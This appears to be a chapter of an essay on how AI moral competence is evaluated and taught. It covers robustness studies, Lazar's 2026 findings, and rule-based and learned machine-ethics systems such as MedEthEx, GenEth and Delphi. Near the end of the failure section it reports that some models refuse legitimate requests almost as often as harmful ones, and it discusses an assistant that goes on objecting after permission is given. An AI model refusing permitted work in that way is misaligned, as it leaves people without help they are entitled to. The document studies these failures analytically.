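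In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper argues that tests should measure competence because people want to predict what a model will do in future. A model that has so far given good answers for the wrong reasons may give bad ones when circumstances change, which would matter a great deal if it were helping to allocate organ transplants.

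They call the first difficulty the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The standard dilemmas and philosophers' responses to them are all over the internet, so a model may be like a student who has already seen the exam. They propose writing new cases that a model cannot have seen and that penalize it for guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother.

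The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations bear on a moral decision, and their weight depends on the context. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but most people accept it if he is about to walk into his own surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. An evaluator can therefore change one detail of a question at a time, including some that matter and some that don't. A competent system should change its answer only for the details that matter.

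A model's answer may also depend on the form of the question. According to UAB Reporter, the *Nature* paper mentions models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. The paper recommends testing each case in several wordings and formats.

The third difficulty is moral pluralism, which no clever question will solve. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, so an answer that is right in one setting may be wrong in another. The paper suggests that a global effort may be needed to develop separate tests for different cultures. Pluralism is less of an obstacle for the diary argument, which concerns only judgements that most competent adults in one community share.

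A system whose verdicts followed the relevant considerations through hundreds of unfamiliar cases would be doing what step 1 calls learning ordinary moral judgements, even if, as a sceptic might say, it passed these tests only by imitating. Whether such a system also understands those judgements matters for other questions, such as whether to praise it, but the diary argument does not depend on the answer.

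### What happened when researchers changed the questions

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, describe how a trivial change to a question can affect a model's moral judgement. In their cases, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model has to choose which of two groups will die. The groups differ in number, age, sex and other characteristics. The original questions called the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg relabelled them "(A)" and "(B)" and changed nothing else.

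They tried this on four openly available models. LLaMa2-7B-chat changed 53 per cent of its choices, Mistral-7B-Instruct 38 per cent, LLaMa3-8B-Instruct 36 per cent and the much larger LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct 20 per cent. A model that picked at random would change half of its choices. The largest model made the same choice across all sixteen versions of a question in only about 13 per cent of cases. These versions also varied the punctuation and the order of the options.

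These models might have been failing at morality or just at questions in this format. To find out, Oh and Demberg wrote an easy version in which one option kills the pedestrians and the other kills nobody. The largest model chose correctly 99 per cent of the time with the original labels and 94 per cent with the letters. LLaMa2-7B-chat fell from about 90 per cent to 51 per cent, which is about chance. The smallest models' reversals are therefore weak evidence about their grasp of morality, because these models had trouble with the letters even when the moral question was trivial.

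Oh and Demberg's breakdown of their results suggests a milder verdict than their conclusion that the larger models fail at moral reasoning. When the two groups differed in only one respect, they counted an answer as unstable if the model did not make the same choice across three versions of the question. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct was unstable in 16 per cent of the cases that set humans against pets, and in 70 per cent of those that set men against women. Random choices would be unstable 75 per cent of the time, so the model was nearly guessing about men and women. But there is no good reason to prefer killing either, so guessing there hardly shows that the model fails at moral reasoning. Declining to choose would have been better, and one model, LLaMa2-13b-chat, mostly did. Oh and Demberg left out its results because their method counted a refusal as an invalid answer.

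They also found a flaw in the earlier study whose questions they were using. The option that spared the larger group came first about three times as often as it came second, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to care about saving more lives.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues were more interested in whether models notice what matters. They had six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) respond to short moral scenarios. Each response had to list the morally relevant features, give them weights totaling 100, say why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. Members of the public responded to the same scenarios. Several hundred other people then compared the responses in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and said which was better at each of the five tasks.

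The researchers used these comparisons to estimate a score, β, for each system, with the human responses fixed at zero. The probability that raters prefer a system's response to a human one is 1/(1 + e^−β), so they prefer the response of a system that scores zero half the time.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published collections, and no model did significantly worse than the humans on any task. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, which means raters would prefer its list about 58 per cent of the time. For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, mixed in irrelevant details and removed words that gave away the moral point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for identifying the relevant features, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 −0.14. Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than the humans at weighting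 them. But no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini did better than the humans at noticing what information was missing.

A score of −0.35 means that raters would still prefer Claude's list about 41 per cent of the time, so the gap is real but modest. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers had chosen the best of several human responses to each scenario. Some of the fall between the two experiments may have causes other than the irrelevant details, since the experiments used different scenarios and different people, and most of the raters lived in North America the first time and in Britain the second. Professional philosophers, who were included in the second experiment, did no better than the public. They may have no special skill with everyday problems, or ordinary raters may not notice it.

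Few other researchers had tested these skills. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 68 asked models for a verdict and 33 asked them to justify it. Only 23 tested whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, some of them indirectly, and three tested whether models could tell when they needed more information. Almost every paper supplied a scenario with the important facts already picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. No paper checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

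This last gap matters most for telling competence from performance. An assistant might say it left the letters alone because they were private when it actually did so because the mother had sounded cross.

### Where the best models stand in 2026

Developers have since replaced all the models in those experiments. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both the scenario study and the survey, now takes a much more favourable view. He writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) that the best models probably reason about moral questions better than the median human.

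Lazar's laboratory has repeated the work on noticing relevant features with 1,000 scenarios instead of 12. The models listed the relevant features of each scenario, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The two lists largely agreed, although a very small model included for comparison did badly. This is good evidence that distractions no longer affect the larger models much. It is weaker evidence that they find the right features, because the test compares each model only with itself, and a model that missed the same feature both times would still appear consistent. Lazar acknowledges that the test may also be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

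A second piece of evidence concerns *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026), for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for what a good analysis of each of 1,000 moral cases should contain. The best models met about 60 to 70 per cent of the criteria. Nobody had measured how many a human analyst would meet, so these scores did not show whether the models did worse than people. Lazar and his colleague Menghang Zhu therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, and the models' lists scored up to 89 per cent when measured against the experts' lists. The models' scores on the original task also rose when the researchers tightened ambiguous wording in the human criteria, so part of the apparent weakness had come from the marking scheme.

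A model can list good considerations without reasoning well with them. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an earlier overview from Lazar's MINT Lab, reports that models in the MoReBench study met on average 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those about logical reasoning.

Lazar thinks the remaining difficulty is coherence, meaning that a system's judgements about different cases make sense together. He and two colleagues wrote series of seven statements in which one morally important quantity kept growing, for example from rescuing one person to rescuing a thousand. They had models choose repeatedly between each statement and an unrelated one. A coherent judge should choose the rescue more often, or at least no less often, as the number of people grows. The models could put each series in the right order about 97 per cent of the time, but when choosing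 between these statements and unrelated ones, even the best scored only 70 to 80 per cent for coherence. A model trained only to predict text scored 10 per cent.

So the best models can say what matters in a case and why, but their judgements across many cases are less coherent than one would expect from a thoughtful person. Most of this evidence comes from Lazar's own laboratory, and almost all of it concerns written descriptions. His group has also labelled 190 video clips to test moral judgement about what a camera records, but it has no human scores to compare with the models'. Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter in April 2026 that he did not believe current systems had moral competence. He and Lazar disagree partly about how much evidence is needed to call a system morally competent.

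The diary argument requires less than either of them, only that a system learn everyday judgements from conversation and extend them sensibly. On present evidence, the best language models would very probably meet that requirement in writing, which would make step 2 false of them. The argument would then offer no reassurance about the most capable systems in use, only about weaker or stranger ones.

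### A dialogue test worked through

Suppose the mother starts again with a new subject, telling the assistant that borrowing a neighbour's ladder without asking is wrong, but giving no reason. Several rules fit her statement. The assistant might conclude that nobody may ever take a ladder without asking, or that nobody may use other people's things at all. It might conclude that the borrowing is wrong because it could inconvenience the neighbour, who may need the ladder. Or it might infer the rule she had in mind, that the owner decides who uses her things, except when something much more important is at stake.

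All four rules give the same verdict on the ladder, so she would learn nothing by repeating the original case. She needs cases where the rules give different verdicts.

| Is it all right to ... | Ladders only | Never use others' things | Owner might need it | Owner decides, with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the neighbour's lawnmower without asking? | Yes | No | No | No |
| take the ladder after she has said "help yourself any time"? | No | No | No | Yes |
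| take the ladder to reach a child trapped by a fire? | No | No | No | Yes |
| take the ladder while she is away for a month? | No | No | Yes | No, or ring her first |

If the assistant sees nothing wrong with taking the lawnmower, it has learned only about ladders and has repeated the mistake it made with the diary and the letters. An objection would show that it has generalised, though perhaps too far.

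An assistant that still objects after learning of the neighbour's standing permission probably thinks the wrong lies in the act of taking, or in the words "without asking", and has missed the point of asking. If it accepts the permission, the mother can test it further by saying that the permission covered the ladder but not the mower.

In a fire, nearly everyone would take the neighbour's ladder, apologise later and expect the neighbour to be glad. An assistant that objects may know the right rule but be unable to weigh it against anything else. If it agrees, the tester should also ask about a weaker excuse, such as wanting to clean the gutters before lunch. An assistant that accepts that too may have learned that any reason overrides the owner's rights.

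The case of **the neighbour who is away** separates consent from inconvenience, because she will not need the ladder. It is also the one case on which sensible people differ a little, since some would say that a close friend could borrow the ladder and tell her afterwards. The mother should accept that answer if the assistant explains that the friend has good grounds for thinking the neighbour would agree. If the assistant says that taking the ladder is fine because the neighbour will never find out, it has learned to consider whether the borrower would be caught rather than whether the neighbour would consent.

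A system that answered yes or no at random would match the last column in all four cases one time in sixteen. With ten such cases, the chance falls to one in 1,024, so a tester can soon rule out luck. The tester should also include both cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no, because an assistant that objects to everything gets two of the four right.

The mother can then ask for reasons and test them. If the assistant says that taking the mower is wrong because the neighbour did not agree, she can add that the neighbour has just left a note offering it. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason did not produce it. Getting the assistant to repeat the principle is a poor substitute. According to the overview from MINT Lab, Nunes and colleagues found in 2024 that the general values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed were almost unrelated to their judgements of particular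 cases. The values explained between 1 and 10 per cent of the variation in the models' judgements, compared with 17 to 38 per cent in humans.

Two more changes would cover the skills that most published tests leave out. The mother could bury the important fact in a long story about a Saturday spent painting the shed, where the only sign of who owns the ladder is a surname on one of the rungs. She could also leave the important fact out and say only that Tom fetched the ladder from next door. A good answer would then ask whether he had permission.

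A language model will have read a great deal about borrowing before the mother teaches it anything, so she should put all the cases to it first. If it gets them right, it has shown competence but has learned nothing from her. To test learning, she would need a norm it cannot already know, such as the custom of an invented village where anyone may take a tool left by the gate but must return it with a small gift. She could then ask about a tool left inside the gate, or a borrower who has nothing to give.

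### What else a failure could mean

Suppose the assistant fails anyway. Its training may have contained nothing relevant, as with the engineering agent. If so, its answers should improve with each explanation, and the mother only needs to continue.

The assistant may also have learned its morals from people with different customs. Where people routinely share tools, taking the ladder without asking is fine, and an assistant that says so is right by local standards. The MINT Lab overview cites work from 2024 that found a similar difference between real models. Those trained mainly on English text put more weight on personal autonomy, while those trained on Chinese text gave priority to family and social cohesion. The mother can check for this by asking the assistant what most people in her street would say. If it predicts their answers correctly, it has learned their judgement, even if it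 does not share it.

Or the assistant may not have understood the language. The same overview reports that ChatGPT and Llama2Chat did no better than chance on a standard test of moral reasoning in Hindi, although GPT-4 performed about as well as graduate students in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The Hindi results probably reflect poor comprehension of Hindi rather than a lack of moral competence. A tester can check comprehension with questions that have no moral content, such as who owns the ladder and where it is now. If the assistant gets those wrong, its verdict on the borrowing is not useful evidence of its moral competence.

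A model may do badly because the test is flawed. Relabelling the options was enough to make LLaMa2-7B-chat guess on a question with an obvious answer, and vague marking criteria made the models in the MoReBench study look worse than they were. Wording each case in several ways and including a few cases with obvious answers will catch most problems of this kind.

Finally, a developer may have trained the system to give the wrong answer. Lazar and two colleagues collected requests for help getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, had been imposed by someone with no right to do so, or plainly deserved an exception. They added other requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both groups at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two groups apart. Lazar attributes the blanket refusals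 to how developers train models to respect rules, rather than to any limit on what the models can understand. An assistant trained like that might still object to the ladder after being shown the neighbour's permission, and different training could remove the objection without making the assistant more intelligent.

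## Teaching machines moral judgement from principles and labelled cases

Researchers in machine ethics try to build systems that can make moral judgements or act on them. Long before language models could discuss everyday moral problems, these researchers had written programs that gave moral verdicts and could do almost nothing else. None of these programs has general intelligence, so if even one of them is morally competent, moral competence does not require general intelligence.

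In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen divided the methods for building machines that make moral judgements into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In a top-down approach, designers choose the moral rules and write them into the machine. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns how to behave from examples or from interacting with people. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes this kind of learning as unguided by any ethical theory. A hybrid approach combines learning with principles supplied by people. For example, a top-down household assistant might have a rule against opening other people's post, while a bottom-up one might have learned from many examples of family arguments about privacy.

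### Adding up pleasure

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have built several of the best-known systems. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first, a top-down program called JEREMY. The program applies Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. For each possible action, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each person affected, from +2 to −2, and how likely that is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

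JEREMY would recommend reading the daughter's diary aloud at dinner if three guests would very probably find it somewhat amusing and the daughter would very probably hate it. The guests contribute 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the daughter contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, for a total of +0.8, while keeping quiet scores zero. With only two guests, the totals would tie, and JEREMY would classify both actions as right.

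Most people would say that the daughter's privacy should not depend on the number of guests, even though the arithmetic is correct. Anderson and her co-authors rejected the theory because it can allow people to violate one person's rights in this way whenever enough others benefit. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross did not explain how to tell which duty is stronger in a given case, except by intuition.

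### How MedEthEx learned a rule

The Andersons built their next program, MedEthEx, to fill this gap for a single question. When a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, should the health worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

MedEthEx gives each option three scores, for how well it satisfies the duties to prevent harm, benefit the patient and respect the patient's autonomy. A score of +2 means the option satisfies the duty as fully as possible, and −2 means it seriously violates it. Accepting a patient's refusal of treatment scores +2 for autonomy if the decision is fully the patient's own and +1 if it is not, for instance because the patient is depressed or misinformed. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1 for autonomy.

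One patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his decision scores −2 for harm, −2 for benefit and +2 for autonomy, while trying again to change his mind scores +2, +2 and −1. Ethicists judge that the health worker should accept. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4 for harm, −4 for benefit and +3 for autonomy.

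Anderson and colleagues taught MedEthEx with this case and three others:

| The patient refuses ... | Ethicists' verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| a drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would add some months, believing he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
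| simple surgery on a facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program then used inductive logic programming, a method for finding logical rules that fit examples marked true or false. Each row is an example of one option being better than another. Reversing the signs gives a false example, in which the worse option is supposed to be the better one. The program searched for conditions that all four true examples meet and none of the false ones do. According to the rule it found, one option is better than another if at least one of these statements is true of the differences between them:

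1. Autonomy is at least +3.
2. Harm is at least −1, benefit is at least −3 and autonomy is at least −1.
3. Harm is at least +1 and autonomy is at least −2.
4. Benefit is at least +3 and autonomy is at least −2.

The published version also includes limits of −4, which every case meets. Under the rule, the health worker should try again only if the decision is not fully the patient's own and the refusal would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

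A simpler program that gave each duty a fixed weight and added up the results could not have fitted all four cases. If the weights are *a* for harm, *b* for benefit and *c* for autonomy, the religious patient's case requires 3*c* > 4(*a* + *b*), and the chemotherapy case requires *a* + *b* > *c*. Together they give 3*c* > 4*c*, so *c* would have to be negative. But the case of the false rumours requires *c* > *b*, and the case of the facial growth requires 2*b* > *c*. These two give 2*c* > *c*, so *c* would have to be positive. The Andersons chose a method that produces logical rules partly because weights are too crude for cases like these.

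Harm and benefit can each be at stake to three degrees, and the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. After learning from four of them, MedEthEx gave the right answer in the other 14. This is a modest result, because statement 1 alone settles the nine cases in which the decision is fully autonomous, and a person could have worked out the same rule by hand in an afternoon.

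So MedEthEx relied heavily on its users' intelligence and needed hardly any of its own. Somebody had to work out that the man with the growth was refusing surgery because he was depressed rather than because he was content with his face. Its questions are meant to help users choose the scores, but it cannot check the answers. MedEthEx gets even more help than the language models in most published tests, since it receives the important facts already converted into numbers.

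### GenEth and the patient who ignores a reminder

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general program that starts with no list of duties and builds one in dialogue with an ethicist. One series of cases concerns whether a car should take control from its driver.

In the first case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist says that the car should leave her alone and names three relevant features: avoiding a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. On these features, leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and +2 relative to intervening. GenEth starts with a rule under which every option counts as better than every other. It then raises the rule's minimum differences until intervening, which scores 0, 0 and −2 relative to leaving her alone, no longer counts as better. Requiring a difference of at least −1 for autonomy is enough.

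The second driver keeps drifting out of his lane, and the ethicist says that the car should take over. The differences are now 0, +2 and −2, so the rule excludes the right answer. GenEth tightens the old condition and adds an alternative, under which an option is better if it scores at least 1 higher for staying in lane.

GenEth can also detect that its list of features is incomplete. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the scores must leave out some difference between them. The ethicist then has to add a feature or allow finer degrees of an existing one. This is a modest form of learning moral judgements from dialogue, although the ethicist supplies all the new ideas.

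The Andersons wanted their principles to guide robots as well as give advice. In Scientific American, they imagine a robot that gives the television remote to one resident of a care home because another chose the programme the day before. They demonstrated a simpler robot, which decides how often to remind a patient to take a medication and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, publish the rule that GenEth learned for this task. Notifying the overseer is better than not notifying if at least one of these statements is true:

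- It is better by at least 1 on minimising harm.
- It is better by at least 3 on maximising benefit.
- The difference is at least −1 on harm, at least −3 on benefit and at least −1 on respect for autonomy.

Suppose a patient ignores a reminder to take her medication and will come to harm without it. Notifying the doctor scores +1 on minimising harm and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. Notifying therefore scores 2 points higher on minimising harm and 2 points lower on autonomy. The robot notifies the doctor because the difference on harm is more than 1.

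Now suppose the medication would only make her a little more comfortable. Notifying scores +1 for benefit, not notifying scores −1, and the two options score equally on harm. The differences are 0 for harm, +2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, which meet none of the three conditions. Swapping the two options gives 0, −2 and +2, which meet the last condition, so the robot should respect her refusal. If the benefit were as large as the scale allows, the benefit scores would be +2 and −2, a difference of 4, and the robot would notify the doctor.

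The robot can update some of these scores itself. More may be at stake the longer a patient goes without the medication, so the robot may decide differently after her second refusal than after her first. The Andersons put a prototype into a small humanoid robot called Nao, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extended the method to a simulated and a real robot for eldercare.

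The Andersons tested what GenEth had learned by putting 28 questions from four subjects to five ethicists. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. But 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four gave the program's answer 95 times out of 112, or about 85 per cent. Their differences from the program were scattered across the questions, and on every question a majority gave the same answer as the program. This is reasonable evidence that the rules matched expert opinion on cases like those the program had learned from.

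Such rules can go badly wrong on other cases. Under the rule GenEth learned from six driving cases, taking control is better whenever it does more to keep the car in its lane. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control only by steering back, then each option is better than the other under the rule. Taking control is better because it keeps the car in its lane, and leaving the driver alone is better because that prevents harm to a person.

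The philosopher Joris Graff argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) that machines working from fixed rules are too rigid to respond to everything that can matter in a situation. The swerving driver is a good example. The Andersons could reply that their rules are not fixed, since an ethicist could add the child as a seventh case and GenEth would revise the rule. But someone would have to think of the child first, preferably before an accident.

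The Andersons' stronger reply is to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree about what is right. They also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. This would restrict such systems to jobs like giving out medication, where the relevant considerations are fairly few and well known. Graff himself accepts that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality. His objection is a strong one against putting a program like GenEth in charge of a household, but much weaker against using one for reminders.

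### Guarini's network

The philosopher Marcello Guarini used a neural network and gave it no list of duties. In each case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network processes a case one phrase at a time and keeps a trace of earlier phrases in memory units. Its output should be 1 if the action is permissible and −1 if it is not. The network is tiny, with eight input units, 24 hidden units, one output unit and roughly 800 adjustable connections.

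Guarini's network was also hard to train. When he corrected it only at the end of each case, some versions never learned the task. Training worked better when he gave it a verdict on each part of the case as it arrived. For example, it might learn that "Jill kills Jack" is impermissible, and then that adding "in self-defence" changes the answer. Even then, networks with fewer than 24 hidden units did not train reliably.

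In later simulations, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others, then plotted the state of its hidden units for all 326. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main direction of variation. In learning the verdicts, the network had also come to arrange cases by similarity, though its training included no information about which cases were alike.

Guarini's network classed abortion-type cases as impermissible, a verdict that is hard to mark as right or wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who wakes up attached to a famous violinist and must stay attached for nine months to keep him alive. She argued that if walking away from him is permissible, so is abortion after rape, because in both cases somebody has forced one person to sustain another. The network's verdict followed from its training, in which Guarini taught it to permit letting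 a person die to escape an imposed burden but to forbid killing for the same reason. He argues, however, that in another respect the network represented one of the abortion-type cases as more like the permissible cases. People sometimes change their minds when they notice a similarity of this kind, but the network could not do so unless Guarini retrained it.

Guarini was interested in whether moral judgement needs principles. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who denies that it does, had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without them. Guarini had already raised doubts about this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. He thinks the network's behaviour fits what he calls contributory standards. Under such a standard, killing always counts against an action, but how much depends on the rest of the case, and self-defence may outweigh it.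 If he is right, the network responded to considerations such as motive and consequence even though nobody had written them down as rules.

The network responded to them only within a very narrow domain, though. It had no phrase for a patient's consent, and its only information about death was which verdicts went with which words. Programs that judge new cases by comparing them with stored ones depend similarly on their examples. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* reports experiments in which every method was likely to answer correctly if someone had supplied at least one matching case in the training set.

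### ETHICS and Delphi

One response was to collect far more examples and write them in ordinary English. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. Online workers wrote and labelled most of them. The longer common-sense examples came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers kept only the posts on which voters overwhelmingly agreed.

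They then trained language models on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. The best of these models, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged about 71 per cent on the ordinary test and about 48 per cent on a harder one. Some tasks gave credit only if every answer in a group of related questions was correct, so guessing would have scored well below half. These results are old, and ALBERT was very small by current standards.

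The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. Its developers combined common-sense cases from ETHICS with several other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains more than 1.6 million labelled judgements, most of them from American online workers. They then trained Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had training in everyday common sense, to predict the labels from descriptions of actions.

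Delphi could handle details that no one had scored. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. Human judges accepted about 92 per cent of its answers on test cases, a result that Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 Per Cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported.

Members of the public soon found that Delphi rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and rated committing genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. After examples spread on Twitter, the developers released new versions with stronger guards against hate speech and prejudice, according to the Brown Political Review.

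An average of 92 per cent can conceal errors of this sort, because test cases resemble training cases and few crowd workers write about genocide. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* describes classifiers trained on Moral Stories, one of the collections in the Norm Bank, that were right 99.8 per cent of the time on ordinary cases. Changing as few as three to five words, so that the right answer also changed, reduced their accuracy to as little as 51 per cent. Wording that merely hinted at a verdict reduced it to 77 per cent, which suggests that the classifiers had little grasp of the reasons for their judgements.

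The peer-reviewed paper on Delphi, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes the system more modestly than the headlines did, as one trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. It reports that Delphi generalised better than language models without this training, but had little cultural awareness and pervasive biases. It also argues for a hybrid approach, in which explicit moral principles correct what the system has learned from people's verdicts.

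### What the examples leave out

Graff has a separate objection to machines like Delphi. Like Yudkowsky, he starts from the fact that examples alone never settle how to judge new cases. He thinks people can judge them because they share what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life, which is roughly a common background of activities, needs and reactions. A child who hears that it is good to share sweets because it makes everyone happy will not conclude that genocide would be fine if it made everyone happy, because she already knows what people fear and what they would never do to one another. A machine without that background may draw such conclusions.

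This explains Delphi's errors well, but so does the possibility that Delphi had learned too little. Phrases about making people happy may have been a good guide to the verdicts in its training data, and it may not have seen enough examples to learn when they were a bad one. If a machine needs to share people's lives to avoid such mistakes, more training on text should leave roughly the same mistakes in place. Lazar's results with distracting details suggest instead that some mistakes do become rarer, even though the models have not shared people's lives. Graff could answer that the models would still go wrong in situations unlike anything people have written about, and written tests are poorly suited to ruling that out.

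In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell makes the related argument that machines need to grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach them ethical ones. She adds that no attempt to teach machines ethics had yet helped much with real situations, which was a fair description of Delphi's generation. Her argument bears on the claim that moral competence requires general intelligence, because a machine with a good grasp of human concepts in general would have gone a long way towards general intelligence.

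In *Morality first?*, Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) criticises the strategy of teaching machines moral values before other kinds, such as prudence, good manners, humour and accuracy. He objects to the choice of examples rather than to learning from them. He thinks the strategy makes sense only if morality is more important than those other values, methods that work for morality will also work for them, and different kinds of value mostly interact by one outweighing another.

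Sharadin doubts all three assumptions. An action might be slightly disrespectful to somebody but improve your own life enormously, and it is far from obvious that the moral consideration should outweigh the benefit. He also does not accept that moral mistakes are always more dangerous than other kinds, since a machine that is insensitive to whether its beliefs are true could do terrible things. Finally, he argues that, on one philosophical view of value, learning morality separately would give a machine a distorted picture of it. Ordinary benchmarks would be poor at revealing the distortion, because a test made from the same kind of labels as the training data would presumably share its blind spots.

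The drop from 99.8 to 51 per cent is a reason to heed the warning about benchmarks, whatever the right theory of value. But Delphi is not a very clear example of putting morality first, because Unicorn had learned a good deal about everyday life before it saw any moral labels, and the labels covered manners as well as morals. Language models now learn about jokes, etiquette and ethics from the same body of text before any special training. The distortion charge also depends on a contested theory of value, and any distortion may do most damage outside ordinary moral judgements. Even someone who thinks that all values are entangled can agree that breaking a promise for convenience is usually wrong.

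Sharadin also points out that learned systems of this kind are largely opaque, so someone who disagrees with a verdict may be unable to find out why the system reached it. MedEthEx is much more transparent. If it recommends trying again, the health worker can see which part of the rule applied and which training case that part came from.

### Competence in a very small domain

Whether any of these systems is a counterexample to the necessity claim depends on why it gets its answers right. Delphi is not a convincing counterexample. It often gave the right verdict and could distinguish saving a child from pleasing one, but morally irrelevant features of the wording also affected its judgement. It performed well on familiar moral cases, but its moral competence was patchy at best.

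GenEth's rule for medication is more promising. The robot contacts the doctor because the patient would otherwise come to harm, which is also why contacting the doctor is appropriate. Without that harm, the robot would have no reason to call, and irrelevant details such as the colour of the patient's bedroom don't affect its decision. Within its tiny domain, the robot responds to the right considerations in the right way without any general intelligence, although people chose those considerations and the starting scores.

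This is a narrow form of moral competence, so the claim that moral competence requires general intelligence is false if it covers narrow competence. Defenders of the claim could object that the robot does not understand what harm is, but they would then have to explain what understanding adds to responding correctly in every case in the domain.

The claim that moral competence requires general intelligence is much more plausible if it is restricted to competence across the whole of everyday life, because almost anything can turn out to matter morally. A system that could recognise what mattered in a family quarrel, a business deal and a hospital ward would have to know something about families, money and illness, and learn about whatever came up next. It would need much of the breadth that makes an intelligence general.

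The medication robot has none of that breadth. Suppose the patient refuses her pills because the nurse has given her another resident's by mistake. A child could discover the mistake by reading the name on the bottle. The robot has scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, but unless someone has told it that the pills are the wrong ones, it will count the missed dose as a harm and notify the doctor that she is refusing her medication.

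## Teaching machines moral judgement from text, feedback and conversation

A current language model would probably handle the patient who refuses another resident's pills better than the medication robot would. If the model were told that the bottle had the wrong name on it, it would very likely say that she shouldn't take the pills, even though no programmer had given it a rule about labels. It could draw on what people have written about medicines, nurses and mistakes. Developers train such a model in several stages, and most of its moral knowledge comes from the first.

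### Predicting what people write

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each word, or piece of a word, from what came before. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After a poor prediction, the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the actual text more likely. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), pretraining accounts for the vast majority of the data that a model ever receives.

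This text is full of people's moral reactions, although nobody has labelled it right or wrong. If a sentence in a novel begins "When she found out that he had read her diary, she was", then "furious" is a much better guess for the next word than "grateful". A model that has learned this has learned something about how people react when someone reads their diary. Advice columns, court reports and quarrels on forums also contain the reasons people give and the excuses they accept. Even Delphi's training data, with well over a million labelled judgements, is small by comparison.

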